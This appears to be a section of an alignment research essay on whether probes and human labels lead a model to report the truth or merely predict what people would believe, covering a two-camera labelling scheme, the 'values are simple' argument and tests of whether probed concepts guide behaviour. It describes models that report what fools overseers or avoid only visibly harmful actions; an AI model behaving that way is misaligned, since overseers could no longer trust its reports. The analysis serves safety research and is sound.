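Simplicity is one reason a model might learn to report what is happening rather than what a person would believe. To predict beliefs, it needs to know what is happening and also what the person can see and how people reason. But this argument assumes that the model's knowledge is already in a form close to human concepts. If it isn't, reporting the truth requires a complicated translation, while a model trained on human text may already have a good way to predict what people believe. Simplicity could therefore favour predicting beliefs over reporting the truth in the models whose concepts differ most from ours.

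Researchers can also create disagreements on purpose by showing labellers the footage from one camera, checking their answers against a second camera the labellers can't see, and training on the corrected labels. This penalizes a reporter that predicts what someone with one camera would believe, but not one that predicts what someone with both would believe, so the problem returns for anything that would fool both cameras. A few corrections also may not be enough, just as a few negated statements weren't in the Paris example.

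Mallen and colleagues' experiments give more direct grounds for hope, since their probes mostly tracked the model's knowledge instead of a character's mistaken answers. But the prompts for their easy training questions named a trustworthy character. The mistakes were also a short, artificial list, which a probe is much less likely to track in place of truth than a capable model's full understanding of what people believe.

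It's unclear whether greater capability helps here. A more capable model should better represent both what is true and what people would believe, so the outcome depends on which of the two the labels and the training method favour. None of the measurements of probe error across model sizes tests this.

### Are values easier to learn than capabilities?

Another optimistic argument concerns harm more than truth. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that human values must be fairly simple, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them and children learn them within a few years. Science and technology can become much more complicated, because no single person has to learn all of them. A model should therefore understand what people value long before it has dangerous capabilities, and a modest number of labels should be enough to identify those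 values in the model.

Some of Wu and Wei's results fit this. By their fitted law, a probe on a Qwen2.5 model needs about 30 times fewer labels to get halfway to its error floor on harmful requests than on factual statements. Most of the harmful requests in their data ask openly for something that nearly any adult would recognize as harmful, while the factual statements include obscure details that few people know. (Cues in the wording may also make the harm task easier.)

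Judging harm requires understanding an action's consequences as well as having values. Two people who agree that stealing is wrong can disagree about whether a program steals data, because only one of them understands the program. When people mislabel the actions of a superhuman system, it will often be because they don't see the consequences, and having simple values doesn't prevent that kind of mistake.

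Labels on cases people understand could teach a model to avoid harm itself, or only to avoid actions that look harmful to people. Both concepts fit the labels and are equally easy to learn, but they differ when an action's harm is hard to see. If the model learns to avoid harm itself, the labels don't have to supply knowledge of an action's consequences, because the model can already predict them and people only need to show it which ones are bad. The argument that values are simple is therefore a good reason to expect that capable models will represent what we mean by harm, but it doesn't show that our labels will lead them to use that concept.

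### Acting on the concept

Even if labels pick out the right concept, a probe that reads it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to decide what to do. Ying and colleagues found that shifting activations along their most general truth direction didn't help a model favour correct answers, and they suggest that this direction may play no part in producing truthful output. Training a model to score well on a probe doesn't necessarily solve this, since training could change the activations that the probe reads without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore need to test whether the concept guides what the model does, including in situations where the model has something to gain by ignoring it.
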